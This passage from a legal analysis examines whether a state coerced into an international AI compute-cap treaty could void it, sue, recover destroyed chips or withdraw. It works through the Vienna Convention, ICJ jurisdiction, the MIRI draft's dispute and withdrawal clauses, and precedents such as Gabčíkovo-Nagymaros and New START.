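Once a party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful solution, for example through negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they have not found one after 12 months, the procedure under Article 66 depends on the subject of the dispute. Either side can take a dispute over Article 53, the rule on treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm, to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), whose judgments are binding. Disputes over coercion, error and fraud go to a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations.

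The commission has five members. Each side chooses two, and those four choose the chair. Rasmussen argues that a state accused of coercion could veto any finding that the treaty was void by declining to take part. This slightly overstates the accused state's power, because the UN Secretary-General fills any places it leaves empty. But the accused state can ignore the commission's report, which is nearly as bad for the state challenging the treaty. If the accused state objects on the last day of the three months allowed, the 12 months for reaching a settlement pass without one, and the commission takes four months to form and a year to report, the challenging state will have waited 31 months for a recommendation.

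### Could C take the United States or China to court?

If A is the United States, C cannot use Article 66, because the United States never ratified the Convention. Customary law has a rule against coerced treaties but does not establish a court to apply it. The ICJ can decide a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and Rasmussen quotes the court's view that this remains true even when a peremptory norm is at stake.

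If A is China, C faces the reservation to Article 66 that China made when it joined the Convention. Armenia has also declared that Article 66 does not bind it, according to the United Nations treaty register. Rasmussen reports that Russia and Ukraine require every party's specific consent before an Article 53 dispute can go to the court. Iceland rejects such reservations and declared in September 2025 that Article 66 is "integral to and inseparable from" the rules on invalidity that it accompanies, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

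States can also accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. The United States did so in 1946, but withdrew its acceptance in the mid-1980s after Nicaragua sued it. The People's Republic of China told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's acceptance, and has never made its own. C could therefore sue either state only if that state agreed to the case or if another treaty gave the court jurisdiction over the dispute.

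A friendly state might try to sue on C's behalf. The ICJ has allowed states to bring cases over obligations that every party to a treaty has an interest in enforcing, as The Gambia did against Myanmar over genocide. Rasmussen thinks a similar case over a coerced treaty is possible, but calls the approach ambitious. The friendly state would have to treat the ban on coerced treaties as a peremptory norm, so that the dispute fell under the part of Article 66 that allows cases to go to the court. Even then, it would face the same lack of consent to the court's jurisdiction as C.

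The UN General Assembly could instead ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which does not require A's consent. The court's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory took seven months. C would need enough votes in the Assembly, and the court might decline to answer if the question was really a dispute between two states. An opinion would not bind A, but other governments would find it harder to say they did not know whether the treaty was valid.

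### What two years of cooperation would cost C

Under Article 45, a state that accepts a treaty once it knows the facts can lose the right to challenge it for error, fraud or corruption, or to end it because of a breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. The rule does not apply to coercion or a conflict with a peremptory norm. Hersch Lauterpacht had argued for the exception for coercion, writing in a passage that Rasmussen quotes that even apparent acquiescence by the coerced state was "irrelevant".

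C's coercion claim should therefore survive two years of inspections, but a fraud claim might not. Suppose C's previous government discovered three months after joining that A had lied about its own data centres, but kept admitting inspectors for another 21 months. C's new government could not say that it had only just found out, because the treaty binds the state, and the previous government's knowledge counts as the state's. The previous government could have protected the claim by protesting in writing and stating that its continued cooperation did not mean it accepted the treaty as valid.

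The time limit would also be fairer to C if it depended on what C could prove. As written, it runs from when C becomes aware of the facts, which may be long before C has evidence that would persuade a commission.

### Does C need a ruling before it can ignore the treaty?

C may never get a binding judgment, so it matters whether it can treat its accession as void without one. Lawyers have disagreed about this since the Convention was drafted, and Rasmussen considers the arguments finely balanced.

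The wording of Article 52 favours C, because it makes a coerced treaty void without requiring the victim to invoke the defect. Lauterpacht's earlier draft would have made coerced treaties invalid only if the ICJ declared them so, and the final text dropped that condition. At the Vienna conference, Cuba's delegate said that such a treaty was void automatically, without any formal declaration. C can also argue that if it needed a ruling and A could prevent one, A could keep the benefits of its threat indefinitely.

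But under Article 42, a state can challenge a treaty's validity only through the Convention, which sets out a procedure. Article 69 likewise refers to a treaty whose invalidity "is established under the present Convention". Treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm are also "void", yet disputes about them go to court under Article 66. The drafters worried that states would falsely claim coercion to escape inconvenient promises. A government that regretted accepting a compute cap would have a motive to do this.

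Rasmussen proposes a compromise in which states may refuse to recognise a treaty they believe is void without waiting for a ruling, but have a practical duty to refuse only after an authoritative ruling. This is a sensible way to treat other states, which may be unable to check C's story. But if C stops complying and a tribunal later finds that A never made the threat, C will have been breaking a valid treaty all along. C would be safer giving notice and, where it can, continuing to comply under protest.

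The duty not to recognise a coerced treaty comes from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. They forbid states from recognising, or helping to maintain, a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm. A breach is "serious" if it is gross or systematic. Rasmussen reasons that a peace treaty obtained through aggression would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a single threat that A never carried out would be serious enough.

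If the duty applied, State D could not rely on C's accession to send inspectors into C, or seize a shipment of chips because C had broken the cap. D could still refuse to sell C chips for its own reasons. Non-recognition would therefore weaken A's legal claims against C but might not end C's isolation.

States might also reach different conclusions. One exporter could treat C as a member with monitored data centres while another treated it as an outsider. Rasmussen fears such a split after a coerced peace treaty, and advises states to withhold recognition provisionally while they seek a judgment from the ICJ. That advice is harder to follow in a dispute with the United States or China, because the court might never give a judgment.

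### What happens if C complains to the Executive Council?

The MIRI draft has its own dispute procedure in Article XI, with much shorter deadlines. A party that raises a concern about another should receive an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed parts of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They hope quick answers will persuade states to wait for a ruling before sabotaging or bombing a suspected AI project.

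If the explanation does not settle the matter, the concerned party can go to the Executive Council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China decide by consensus on that council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, keeps the same deadlines but has a larger council that votes by majority.

| | Vienna Convention | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
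|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | At least three months to object, then 12 months to find a solution | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain | The same |
| Who considers the dispute | A five-member commission, or the ICJ for Article 53 | The United States and China, at first | 15 states, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Votes needed | A majority | Consensus | A majority |
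| Possible result | A recommendation, or a binding judgment from the ICJ | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, a call for sanctions or a recommendation of protective action | The same |

Article XI is a poor fit for C's complaint because its procedure covers concerns about how parties implement the agreement, including misuse of protective actions, while C claims that it never validly joined. The council's listed powers do not include annulling C's accession or paying for its chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages its members to take suitable disputes to the ICJ, but Article XI of the MIRI draft does not mention the court.

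The council would also include A, the state that C accuses. Neither version requires a member to stand aside when the council considers that member's conduct. If the council had two members and decided by consensus, A could block any finding against itself, even if B believed C. On a council of 15, A would have one vote and might lose, though the other members could still have political reasons to support it.

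A could use the same procedure against C. Once C gives notice that its accession is void, A can report it for possible non-compliance and expect an explanation within five days. Under the two-member version, B can block a council decision to punish C if it sympathises with C. But B cannot stop A from taking protective action alone, because Article XII does not require the council's prior approval.

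C should therefore be careful about restarting large training runs while the dispute continues. Under Article II of the draft, unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed" to have the aim of creating superintelligence. A could cite that assumption as grounds for an attack on C's data centres. C would argue that a void treaty cannot authorise anything against it, and that the UN Charter still protects it. This is a good legal argument, but a tribunal might not hear it until after the attack.

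The Vienna Convention preserves any separate dispute procedure that binds the parties, so the council might argue that C has to use Article XI first. C could object that the council's authority depends on the accession C is challenging. Someone still has to decide whether that accession was valid, and it should be someone other than A.

### Would the rest of the agreement survive?

C cannot claim coercion to escape the compute cap while keeping the clauses it likes, because Article 44 does not allow it to void only part of a coerced treaty.

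C has more choice in a case of fraud, because it can challenge the whole agreement or only the clauses affected by the lie. Suppose A falsely told C that inspectors would never interview researchers working on military projects, and C wants to remove only the clause on interviews. The rest of the agreement could probably operate without that clause. But A and B could argue that they would not have let C join without it, since they need interviews to check whether C is doing banned research. If they are right, the clause fails the separability test.

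The main parts of the MIRI draft depend on each other. A compute cap is hard to enforce without monitoring chips, and monitoring is less useful if researchers can develop methods that need far less computing. A partial challenge is therefore most likely to succeed against a minor provision.

When force is used to make one state join a multilateral treaty, the better reading of Article 52 is that only that state's consent is invalid. The article makes "a treaty" void if force procured its "conclusion", which could suggest that one coerced accession voids the treaty for everybody. But the other states concluded the treaty freely, and force procured only the one state's consent to join it. Article 69 supports this reading because it expressly deals with the invalidity of one state's consent to a multilateral treaty.

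The agreement between A and B would then continue without C. Under Article 55, unless the agreement said otherwise, it would not end just because several departures took its membership below the number needed for entry into force. But if A had used force to make B sign the original agreement, that agreement could not survive, because a treaty between two parties needs both of them.

A successful claim under Article 53 would void the whole agreement. The parties would then have to undo, as far as possible, anything they had done in reliance on the clause that conflicted with the peremptory norm. If that clause was the one permitting protective actions, this duty would clearly cover equipment seized under it, but it is less clear that it would cover chips that C had destroyed to comply with a different clause.

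If C won, it would also become a holdout state again. Under Article I of the draft, states outside the agreement do not get access to AI chips that could help build superintelligence without supervision. A and B could still refuse to sell to C, as long as they did not threaten force. Winning would therefore free C from the cap but would not give it new chips.

### What could C recover?

By the time C sends its notice, it has destroyed 50,000 of its 200,000 chips under the agreement. It has admitted inspectors to its data centres, and a company in C has cancelled a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

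Under Article 69, parties to an invalid treaty can require one another to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed if they had not acted on it. Ending a valid treaty would give C much less, because Article 70 releases the parties only from future duties and does not undo their past actions. So the destroyed chips give C a good reason to plead coercion even if it could leave the treaty.

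Article 69 also protects actions taken in good faith before a state invoked the invalidity, so what B's inspectors did before then is not unlawful merely because C's consent later proved void. The protection does not cover anything they do after C gives notice, so C benefits from giving notice early. B, in turn, can ask C to restore benefits that B provided, such as cheap access to AI services.

A cannot rely on these rules, because they do not apply to a party responsible for coercion or fraud. Read very literally, this exclusion might also stop C from demanding restoration from A under Article 69. That would make little sense, since the exclusion is meant to deny A the benefit of its own threat. C would in any case have a separate claim for reparation, because threatening unlawful force is itself a wrong. If C had pleaded error instead, no party would be at fault, and each could ask the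 others to restore what they had gained.

The chips are the easiest loss to price. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues use, 50,000 H100s would be worth about $1.56 billion. If comparable chips cost half as much by the time of the award, A could replace them for about $780 million, but C would ask for their value on the day it destroyed them, plus interest.

C could also claim lost income. If customers would have rented each chip 60 per cent of the time at $2 an hour, C would have lost about $526 million a year before deducting the cost of electricity and staff. It could not recover both the chips' full value and all their later rent, because the price of a chip already reflects what its buyer expects to earn from it.

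A would argue that C would have suffered some or all of its loss even without the threat. A and B might lawfully have stopped selling C spare parts, and some of C's chips would then have failed anyway. They might also have persuaded C to join through sanctions alone. C would have to show how much of its loss came from the accession that A procured by force.

New chips might be worth more to C than money if A and B controlled the supply. But to provide them, A would have to send hardware to a state outside the AI agreement, which its promises to B might forbid. A would still have its duty to C, but those promises would make a cash payment more likely.

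### Secrets and lost time

Inspectors may have learned how C trains its models, where its data centres are and how well it protects them. A can return documents and delete files, and a court could order it not to use the information, much as the ICJ ordered Australia to keep Timor-Leste's papers sealed. But A's military planners would still remember any data centre locations they had learned, and C cannot easily move a data centre.

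In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body gives everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. In the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. C would be more likely to keep its secrets under the second draft, although its government would still have to trust the agency's staff.

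The calculations lost when the training run was cancelled would be cheap to carry out later. At the speed assumed earlier, C's remaining 150,000 chips could complete them in just under six days. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $42 million, which C never spent on the cancelled run.

The company lost two years of using the model, finding customers and learning how to build a better one. Some of its engineers may have left for other jobs. The company might have become a serious competitor or failed within six months. A tribunal could award something for lost profits if the company had signed contracts, but it would struggle to price the lost chance of catching up with the leading developers.

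That chance may have been unusually good. A and B had also promised not to train above the cap, so if they kept their word, the frontier stayed roughly where it was while C was a member. If C had not been coerced into joining, it could have spent those two years catching up. A would reply that C had no right to profit from other states' restraint, but C had no duty to join them, and restoration is meant to return C to the position it would have had.

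### Why a ruling may come too late

A case at the ICJ can take much longer than the two years C has already lost. In a dispute that Rasmussen cites, the court found in 2005 that Uganda was responsible for its military actions in Congo, and it decided the reparations in 2022. Timor-Leste's challenge to its treaty with Australia lasted nearly four years and ended without a ruling.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months. A 31-month conciliation would last about five times as long. If the AI agreement collapsed during the conciliation and A and B resumed training, C could win its case but have too few chips and engineers left to compete. If superintelligence proved as dangerous as MIRI believes, a later payment of $1.56 billion would be useless.

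Delay could harm A too. If C resumed training because it honestly but wrongly believed that its accession was void, a judgment in A's favour years later could not erase C's new model or the methods C had published. A would therefore also want an early decision, though it might prefer one from a council on which it sits.

An interim order would help C more than a late award. The ICJ took less than three months to protect Timor-Leste's documents, and it could in principle order A just as quickly not to demand, while the case continued, that C destroy its remaining 150,000 chips. But the court can make such an order only if it appears to have jurisdiction, so C would still need A's consent.

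## Could a state leave without proving a defect?

State C may have a good claim that State A coerced it into the AI agreement, but no court that can hear it. C might do better to accept that the agreement is valid and look for a lawful way to leave. Easier exits help explain why states so rarely plead invalidity. Coercion and fraud are hard to prove, and the accusation offends a government that the accuser may still need. As Klabbers points out, the easiest way to terminate a treaty is for the parties to agree to end it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows this if every party consents, and nobody has to prove a defect.

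C could therefore start by asking the other parties to release it, perhaps offering to keep some inspections. If they refuse, C needs a right to leave without their consent.

### Withdrawal clauses

Many arms-control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party usually has to give notice, but it does not need a court to agree.

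The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001. According to Finke, he said that the treaty made it harder for the government to protect Americans from future terrorist or "rogue-state" missile attacks, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. Bush's reasons could not have supported a claim that the treaty was invalid, because they concerned events long after 1972.

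North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was much more contentious. The treaty requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during its dispute with nuclear inspectors, and suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' agency.

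Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a full three months' notice again in 2003. If it only suspended the notice period, one day might have been enough, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention suspension. Many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. C would risk a similar dispute if it gave notice while inspectors were asking about a hidden data centre.

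If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Klabbers reports that the International Law Commission thought peace and boundary treaties ruled out unilateral exit, while some of its members saw an implied right to leave alliances. An AI agreement fits neither group. C could argue that states expect to be able to leave arms-control treaties. The other parties would answer that the negotiators knew the standard withdrawal clause and left it out, which seems the better argument if the negotiators had discussed such a clause and rejected it.

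### Twelve months or four

The MIRI draft has an extraordinary-events clause with 12 months' notice. That is long compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90 days, but the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year. More unusually, during those 12 months the departing state must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. To do this, it must either put its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable.

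Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they could readily find. They want barriers to withdrawal because if one state left to build superintelligence, others might follow.

C would lose a lot by leaving on these terms. Its remaining 150,000 chips would be worth about $4.7 billion at the draft's 2025 prices. It could keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, but at the speed assumed earlier, one such cluster would take nearly five years to perform 10^24 calculations. C would have less computing power outside the agreement than as a member, when its data centres could at least run existing AI applications.

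So a coerced state is free to leave only in a narrow sense. C could decide for itself that its supreme interests were at stake, although A might object that a threat made before C joined was not the kind of event the clause covers. But if C left under the clause, it would not get its destroyed chips back, would lose the rest, and would remain exposed to protective action. A successful plea of coercion would let C keep its remaining chips and claim for its losses, so A cannot use the exit clause to answer that plea.

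A and B could even change the clause before C used it. Under Article XIV of the draft, amendments take effect once the members of the Executive Council agree, and A and B are its only members. They could extend the notice period to five years without C's consent.

C might give notice but refuse to surrender its chips. The draft does not clearly make withdrawal conditional on certification, so C could argue that it would stop being a party after 12 months anyway. A and B could still bring a claim for C's breach during the notice period, and might treat the refusal as evidence that C was planning a dangerous project. C's safest course would be to declare that its accession is void and that, if it is not, C withdraws, so that it does not concede that the agreement ever bound it.

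In the July 2026 paper, Finke recommends only four months' notice. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that was once far behind but now has enough chips to train at the agreed limit. If that state begins to build a data centre, the parties need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau.

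The notice period in the MIRI draft is meant to protect the parties that stay, while Finke's is meant to protect a party that needs to leave and compete. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a party that had to wait a year could fall behind before it was free to respond.

But Finke's calculation assumes a limit as large as one American data centre's contribution to a current frontier training run. The MIRI draft's cap is far lower. About 1,000 H100s could reach it in a month, and a state might fit those into a building it already owns, so construction times are a poor guide to the right notice period under that draft. Finke also warns that data centres may become quicker to build.

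### When another party breaks the agreement

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets states respond to a "material breach", which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If B trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it has violated the central promise of the MIRI draft. Klabbers gives a reporting duty as an example of a less central provision, and a report that arrives three days late would hardly justify ending an AI agreement. A false report that hides 10,000 chips could justify ending it, because the cap depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

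The other parties' options depend on how many parties the agreement has. If A and B are the only parties, A can terminate the agreement or suspend all or part of it. If there are more, the others can terminate it only by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the agreement between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if one state's breach radically changes everyone's position. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it wrote this last rule, but a compute cap would probably qualify too, because if B secretly builds a much stronger model, every state that has obeyed the cap is worse off.

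Suspension is poorly suited to AI agreements, however. Under Article 72, a state that suspends a treaty must not obstruct its later resumption. Suppose state A responds to state B's breach by training its own model above the cap. A could later delete the model or put it under inspection, but its engineers would keep what they had learned, so B might reasonably doubt that this restored the old position.

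A state with a strong case that another party breached a treaty may still prefer to use the withdrawal clause, because it can then leave even if others reject its account of the breach. Scher and colleagues note that the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

### The dams on the Danube

Article 62 lets a state leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. The change must also "radically" transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. A mistaken belief held at signing comes under the separate rule on error.

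Hungary tested the rule in a dispute over dams. In 1977 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of locks and dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute on its own territory, which took between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later.

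Hungary gave the International Court of Justice five reasons for ending the treaty, including changed circumstances. It argued that the treaty had been a vehicle for "socialist integration", which had disappeared, and that both countries had moved to market economies. It also said that a treaty once consistent with environmental protection had become "a prescription for environmental disaster". Slovakia, which inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split, replied that none of this changed the nature of the obligations.

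The court rejected Hungary's claim in 1997 in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Judgment)*. The judges accepted that political conditions had changed, but did not consider the old conditions an essential basis of the parties' consent. The project might have become less profitable, but that did not radically change what the parties had to do. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had provisions that could take account of it. The judges also emphasised the stability of treaty relations and limited the plea to exceptional cases.

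Hungary's argument about breach failed largely because of its timing. Czechoslovakia was entitled to prepare the substitute scheme, and broke the treaty only when it put the scheme into operation in October 1992, five months after Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty. Hungary had also broken the treaty first. By the same reasoning, A could not terminate an AI agreement because B was preparing to exceed the cap, unless the preparations broke an essential rule, such as the ban on large unmonitored clusters.

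A third argument, that the treaty had become impossible to perform, also failed. The United Nations' *International Court of Justice Delivers Judgement on Dispute Between Hungary and Slovakia* (1997) reports that the court found both states in breach and told them to carry out the treaty, taking account of what had happened since 1989. Hungary was still bound by the treaty five years after declaring it over. The court applied these rules largely as customary law, so they also matter to the United States.

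Klabbers finds that courts typically acknowledge the rule on changed circumstances but decline to apply it. In one outlier he describes, the EU suspended a trade agreement with Yugoslavia while that country was breaking up, and a German wine importer challenged the suspension. The European Court of Justice accepted it after checking only whether EU governments had made a "manifest error". A court in A might be just as lenient if a local company challenged A's suspension of an AI agreement, but its ruling would not bind B.

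### When algorithms outgrow the cap

Better algorithms let developers do more with each calculation. If algorithms become three times more efficient every year, then in three years 10^24 FLOP will do work that takes 27 times as much compute today. If they become six times more efficient every year, the figure is 216 times.

Both rates are illustrative assumptions. Scher and colleagues write that the capability of models trained with a given amount of computing "increases rapidly over time", but give no annual rate. A rate measured before the agreement might also be a poor guide to progress under the MIRI draft's research ban, so the table includes a slower rate in case the ban mostly works.

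| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Work that 10^24 FLOP can do after three years, by the standards of signing day | FLOP then needed to match a model that took 10^24 at signing | Time until that model needs less than 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |

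The last column matters because training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. At the fastest rate, less than three years after signing, developers could train a model as powerful as the best one the agreement originally allowed, and they could do it without telling anyone. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the cap to train. Developers could match it within the cap after about nine months at the fastest rate, or 15 months at the middle one.

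Suppose A invokes Article 62 after three years at the fastest rate. It says it accepted the cap because it kept dangerous systems out of reach, and that the cap no longer does so. This complaint is reasonable, and A may well be able to show that the old link between computing and capability was an essential basis of its consent.

The claim would still probably fail, because the drafters foresaw the change. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the cap to become more capable, "potentially much more", even before the agreement takes effect. They accept that the research ban may not stop all progress. Their draft provides for tests of new models, lower thresholds if the tests justify them, and a review conference every three years. A could reply that it had foreseen gradual progress but not a factor of 216. This argument would be stronger if the progress came from a method nobody had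 imagined, although Scher and colleagues also anticipate AI that does not use present methods.

A second problem is that A must still only stay below 10^24 FLOP, and better algorithms let it do more within that limit. The agreement protects A less than before, but Article 62 requires a radical change in A's remaining obligations. A cut in the cap to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, made by the technical body to restore the original level of safety, might qualify. But A would have accepted the body's power to lower the cap when it signed, and as a council member it could veto the cut.

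If A's own laboratories had secretly done the banned research that produced the gains, Article 62 would exclude its claim outright.

### When an outsider catches up

Finke suggests a more promising use of Article 62, for cases where a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties have. Suppose State D was years behind when A and B signed. It then acquires a large supply of chips, starts a frontier project and refuses to join. A and B still have to keep their models below a cap that doesn't bind D.

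This is a stronger case because the cap no longer does what A and B adopted it to do. They accepted restraint on the understanding that nobody else could overtake them, and compliance now means giving up the lead to D. A court might see that as a radical change in the burden of the agreement. But the number in the cap would be the same, so a strict court could say A had only made a worse bargain than it expected.

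Foresight would be a problem here too. Scher and colleagues predict that if the United States and China stopped without global enforcement, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so their draft includes sanctions and protective action against outsiders. A would have to argue that it had foreseen the danger but not the failure of every measure against it. If the agreement instead contained Finke's exit clause, which is designed for this situation, the clause would be even clearer evidence that the parties had foreseen it, but A could then use the clause and would not need Article 62.

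### Stopping without leaving

A state may also stop complying without leaving the treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending participation instead, and accused the United States of non-compliance. It refused inspections and stopped sharing data about its forces, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld some of its own data in response. No court ruled on the dispute, and the treaty has since expired.

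The treaty had no clause allowing one side to suspend it, so Russia needed a justification from general treaty law. Article 60 could have provided one if the United States had committed a material breach. Otherwise, Russia's refusal of inspections was itself a breach. Either way, Russia got what it wanted in practice, and proving the suspension unlawful would not have enabled the United States to send inspectors to Russian bases.

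A legal claim can still be useful to a state that stops complying. Finke expects powerful states to keep an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties can switch off each other's chips. A state that identifies a breach and suspends only the related obligations can say that it still generally keeps its promises. Suspension also leaves the treaty in place, so the two sides can resume it without negotiating a new one.

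A could probably manage without such a claim, because few states could force it to comply. C is more vulnerable. If C restarts large training runs without explanation, B and the chip-exporting countries will probably conclude that it has cheated. Some of them may refuse to join sanctions against C if, before restarting, it sends them the record of A's threat and declares its accession void.

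## Should agreements signed under pressure be open to challenge, and can drafting settle it?

State C may have joined the AI agreement under heavy pressure and still have no legal way out, because the grounds for challenging a treaty are deliberately narrow. States could widen them by agreeing, for example, that a crippling embargo counts as coercion, or that hiding an unreleased model is fraud even if nobody asked about it. Whether that would be an improvement depends largely on which states would use the wider grounds.

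### The case for more ways out

No world legislature makes treaties for states, so a treaty binds C only because C agreed to it. If C agreed to avoid economic ruin, its signature is poor evidence that it wanted the treaty. In a United Nations debate on the draft law of treaties, one speaker traced the rules on fraud and coercion to the principle that states are equals. But a government that accepts a bad trade deal because it is in debt has still consented in the ordinary sense, so we can't use the idea of consent alone to decide how much pressure is too much.

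Wider grounds for challenge might also make threats less rewarding. Rasmussen argues that the ban on coerced treaties deters best when years have passed without a state successfully breaking it, because a cautious government then cannot tell how hard it would be to get away with breaking it. The same reasoning would support voiding a treaty that a state obtained by cutting off another state's food or medicine.

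But this deterrent would be weaker for AI than for territory. A conqueror needs other states to accept its new border for decades, so it loses a great deal if the treaty is void. If State A forces C under a compute cap, A benefits every month that C complies, even if a tribunal later declares C's accession void. Having to pay C for its losses would probably deter A more than having the accession declared void.

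Fairness is another argument for allowing challenges. Sierra Leone, in comments that AALCO records, said the rules on invalidity mattered particularly to former colonies, some of which still had to live with "one-sided agreements". C could make a similar complaint. Developers in A and B created the danger, A and B hold the seats on the Executive Council, and C has to give up computing power. Finke expects the signatories of an AI agreement to press other states to join because the risk threatens all of humanity. That is a good reason to want C in the agreement, but it does not explain why C should bear the burden. Even so, giving C a vote or a payment would address this complaint more directly than a right to challenge the treaty.

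### The case for holding states to their promises

A weak state often has little to offer a strong one except its promises. Rasmussen cites the scholar Daniel Schwartz, who suggested that weaker states lose more from the ban on coerced peace treaties than stronger ones do. If C could disown any promise it made under economic pressure, A would stop accepting C's promises and might keep the embargo in place until C had shipped its chips abroad or destroyed them. C would then have lost its hardware in return for a legal right it might never be able to use.

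Wider grounds would also invite false claims. Some lawyers feared this even from a rule limited to armed force. The International Law Commission replied that a coercion rule confined to force in breach of the UN Charter was no more open to abuse than the other grounds for invalidating a treaty. That reply would not hold for a rule that also covered tariffs and chip controls. States sign nearly every security treaty under some kind of pressure, so a new government could almost always find something in the old negotiations to complain about.

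Powerful states would use the wider grounds too. State A could say that an enormous training run in State B had put it under unbearable political pressure, and few countries could punish A if the claim was false. State C's departure would leave 200,000 chips unmonitored, which is serious, but A's departure would probably end the agreement.

The collapse of an agreement limiting AI could also hurt people in countries that had nothing to do with the dispute. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They also expect leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building the system themselves. Each state that leaves the agreement makes abandoning it look more sensible to the others.

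This argument is weaker against letting C leave than against letting A leave. The agreement between A and B would survive C's departure, and the two might manage quite well without C as long as it still had no frontier developer.

### Burlamaqui and a shared catastrophe

Burlamaqui feared that a winner who could not rely on the loser's promises would go on to destroy the loser. The same argument applies to AI. If A believes that C's data centres could one day kill everyone, and C's promise to limit them is worthless, A may decide to bomb the data centres.

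But A relies less on C's promise than the winner of an eighteenth-century war relied on the loser's. Inspectors can tell A what C is doing whether or not C's accession is valid, and A can stop selling C chips. C also has its own reason to observe the cap if it believes the danger is real, whereas a state that has lost a province has no such reason to want the peace terms to last.

Rasmussen distinguishes two modern forms of Burlamaqui's objection. The broad form holds that a rule must be mistaken if it gets in the way of peace. Rasmussen answers that laws often forbid an option that would be best in one case because forbidding it gives better results across all cases. The narrow form accepts the rule but would allow an exception when peace is urgent. Rasmussen replies that concessions encourage further demands, that exceptions weaken the rule, and that states which keep to rules come to see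 a law-abiding world as in their own interest.

The point about concessions applies only if the agreement is lopsided. Germany grew stronger by taking the Sudetenland. If A accepts the same cap as C, it gains much less from C's accession. But if A exempts its own laboratories, it has used a threat to weaken a competitor and has every reason to try again. The point about exceptions applies in either case. If A may threaten to bomb a country to get an AI treaty, another state will claim the same right over laboratories that study dangerous viruses.

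Rasmussen's reasoning about results across all cases is harder to apply because it depends on the world surviving a bad result in one case and benefiting from the rule in later ones. If C were weeks away from building a system that would kill everyone, it would make little sense to let C finish so that states would be less tempted to coerce each other in future.

But that argument is about stopping a project in an emergency, and it does not show that a treaty C signed under threat should bind C for decades. C is also far from having such a project, and the 10 per cent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues cite is for AI development as a whole. There is therefore a good case for keeping the rule against armed coercion without an exception for AI. The case for extending the rule to economic pressure is weaker, and negotiators could address much of the unfairness through the treaty's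 wording.

### Putting facts and assumptions in writing

The parties could exchange baseline declarations before they sign, and each could warrant that its own is true and complete. This would mainly affect fraud claims, because A would receive B's declaration before being bound and could more easily show that B had lied to obtain A's consent. The warranty should also cover unreleased models and approved projects. If the treaty made a false declaration a breach, A could respond to chips missing from B's declaration without proving that B's officials knew about them.

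The drawback is that B has to reveal its facilities before it knows whether A will sign. Honest mistakes would also become breaches unless the treaty allowed a margin of error, and even a small margin is risky. If B declares 300,000 chips, a 2 per cent margin covers 6,000, which could reach the compute cap in about five days at the speed assumed for C's chips. A sensible clause might excuse miscounts of scattered chips but not the omission of a whole data centre.

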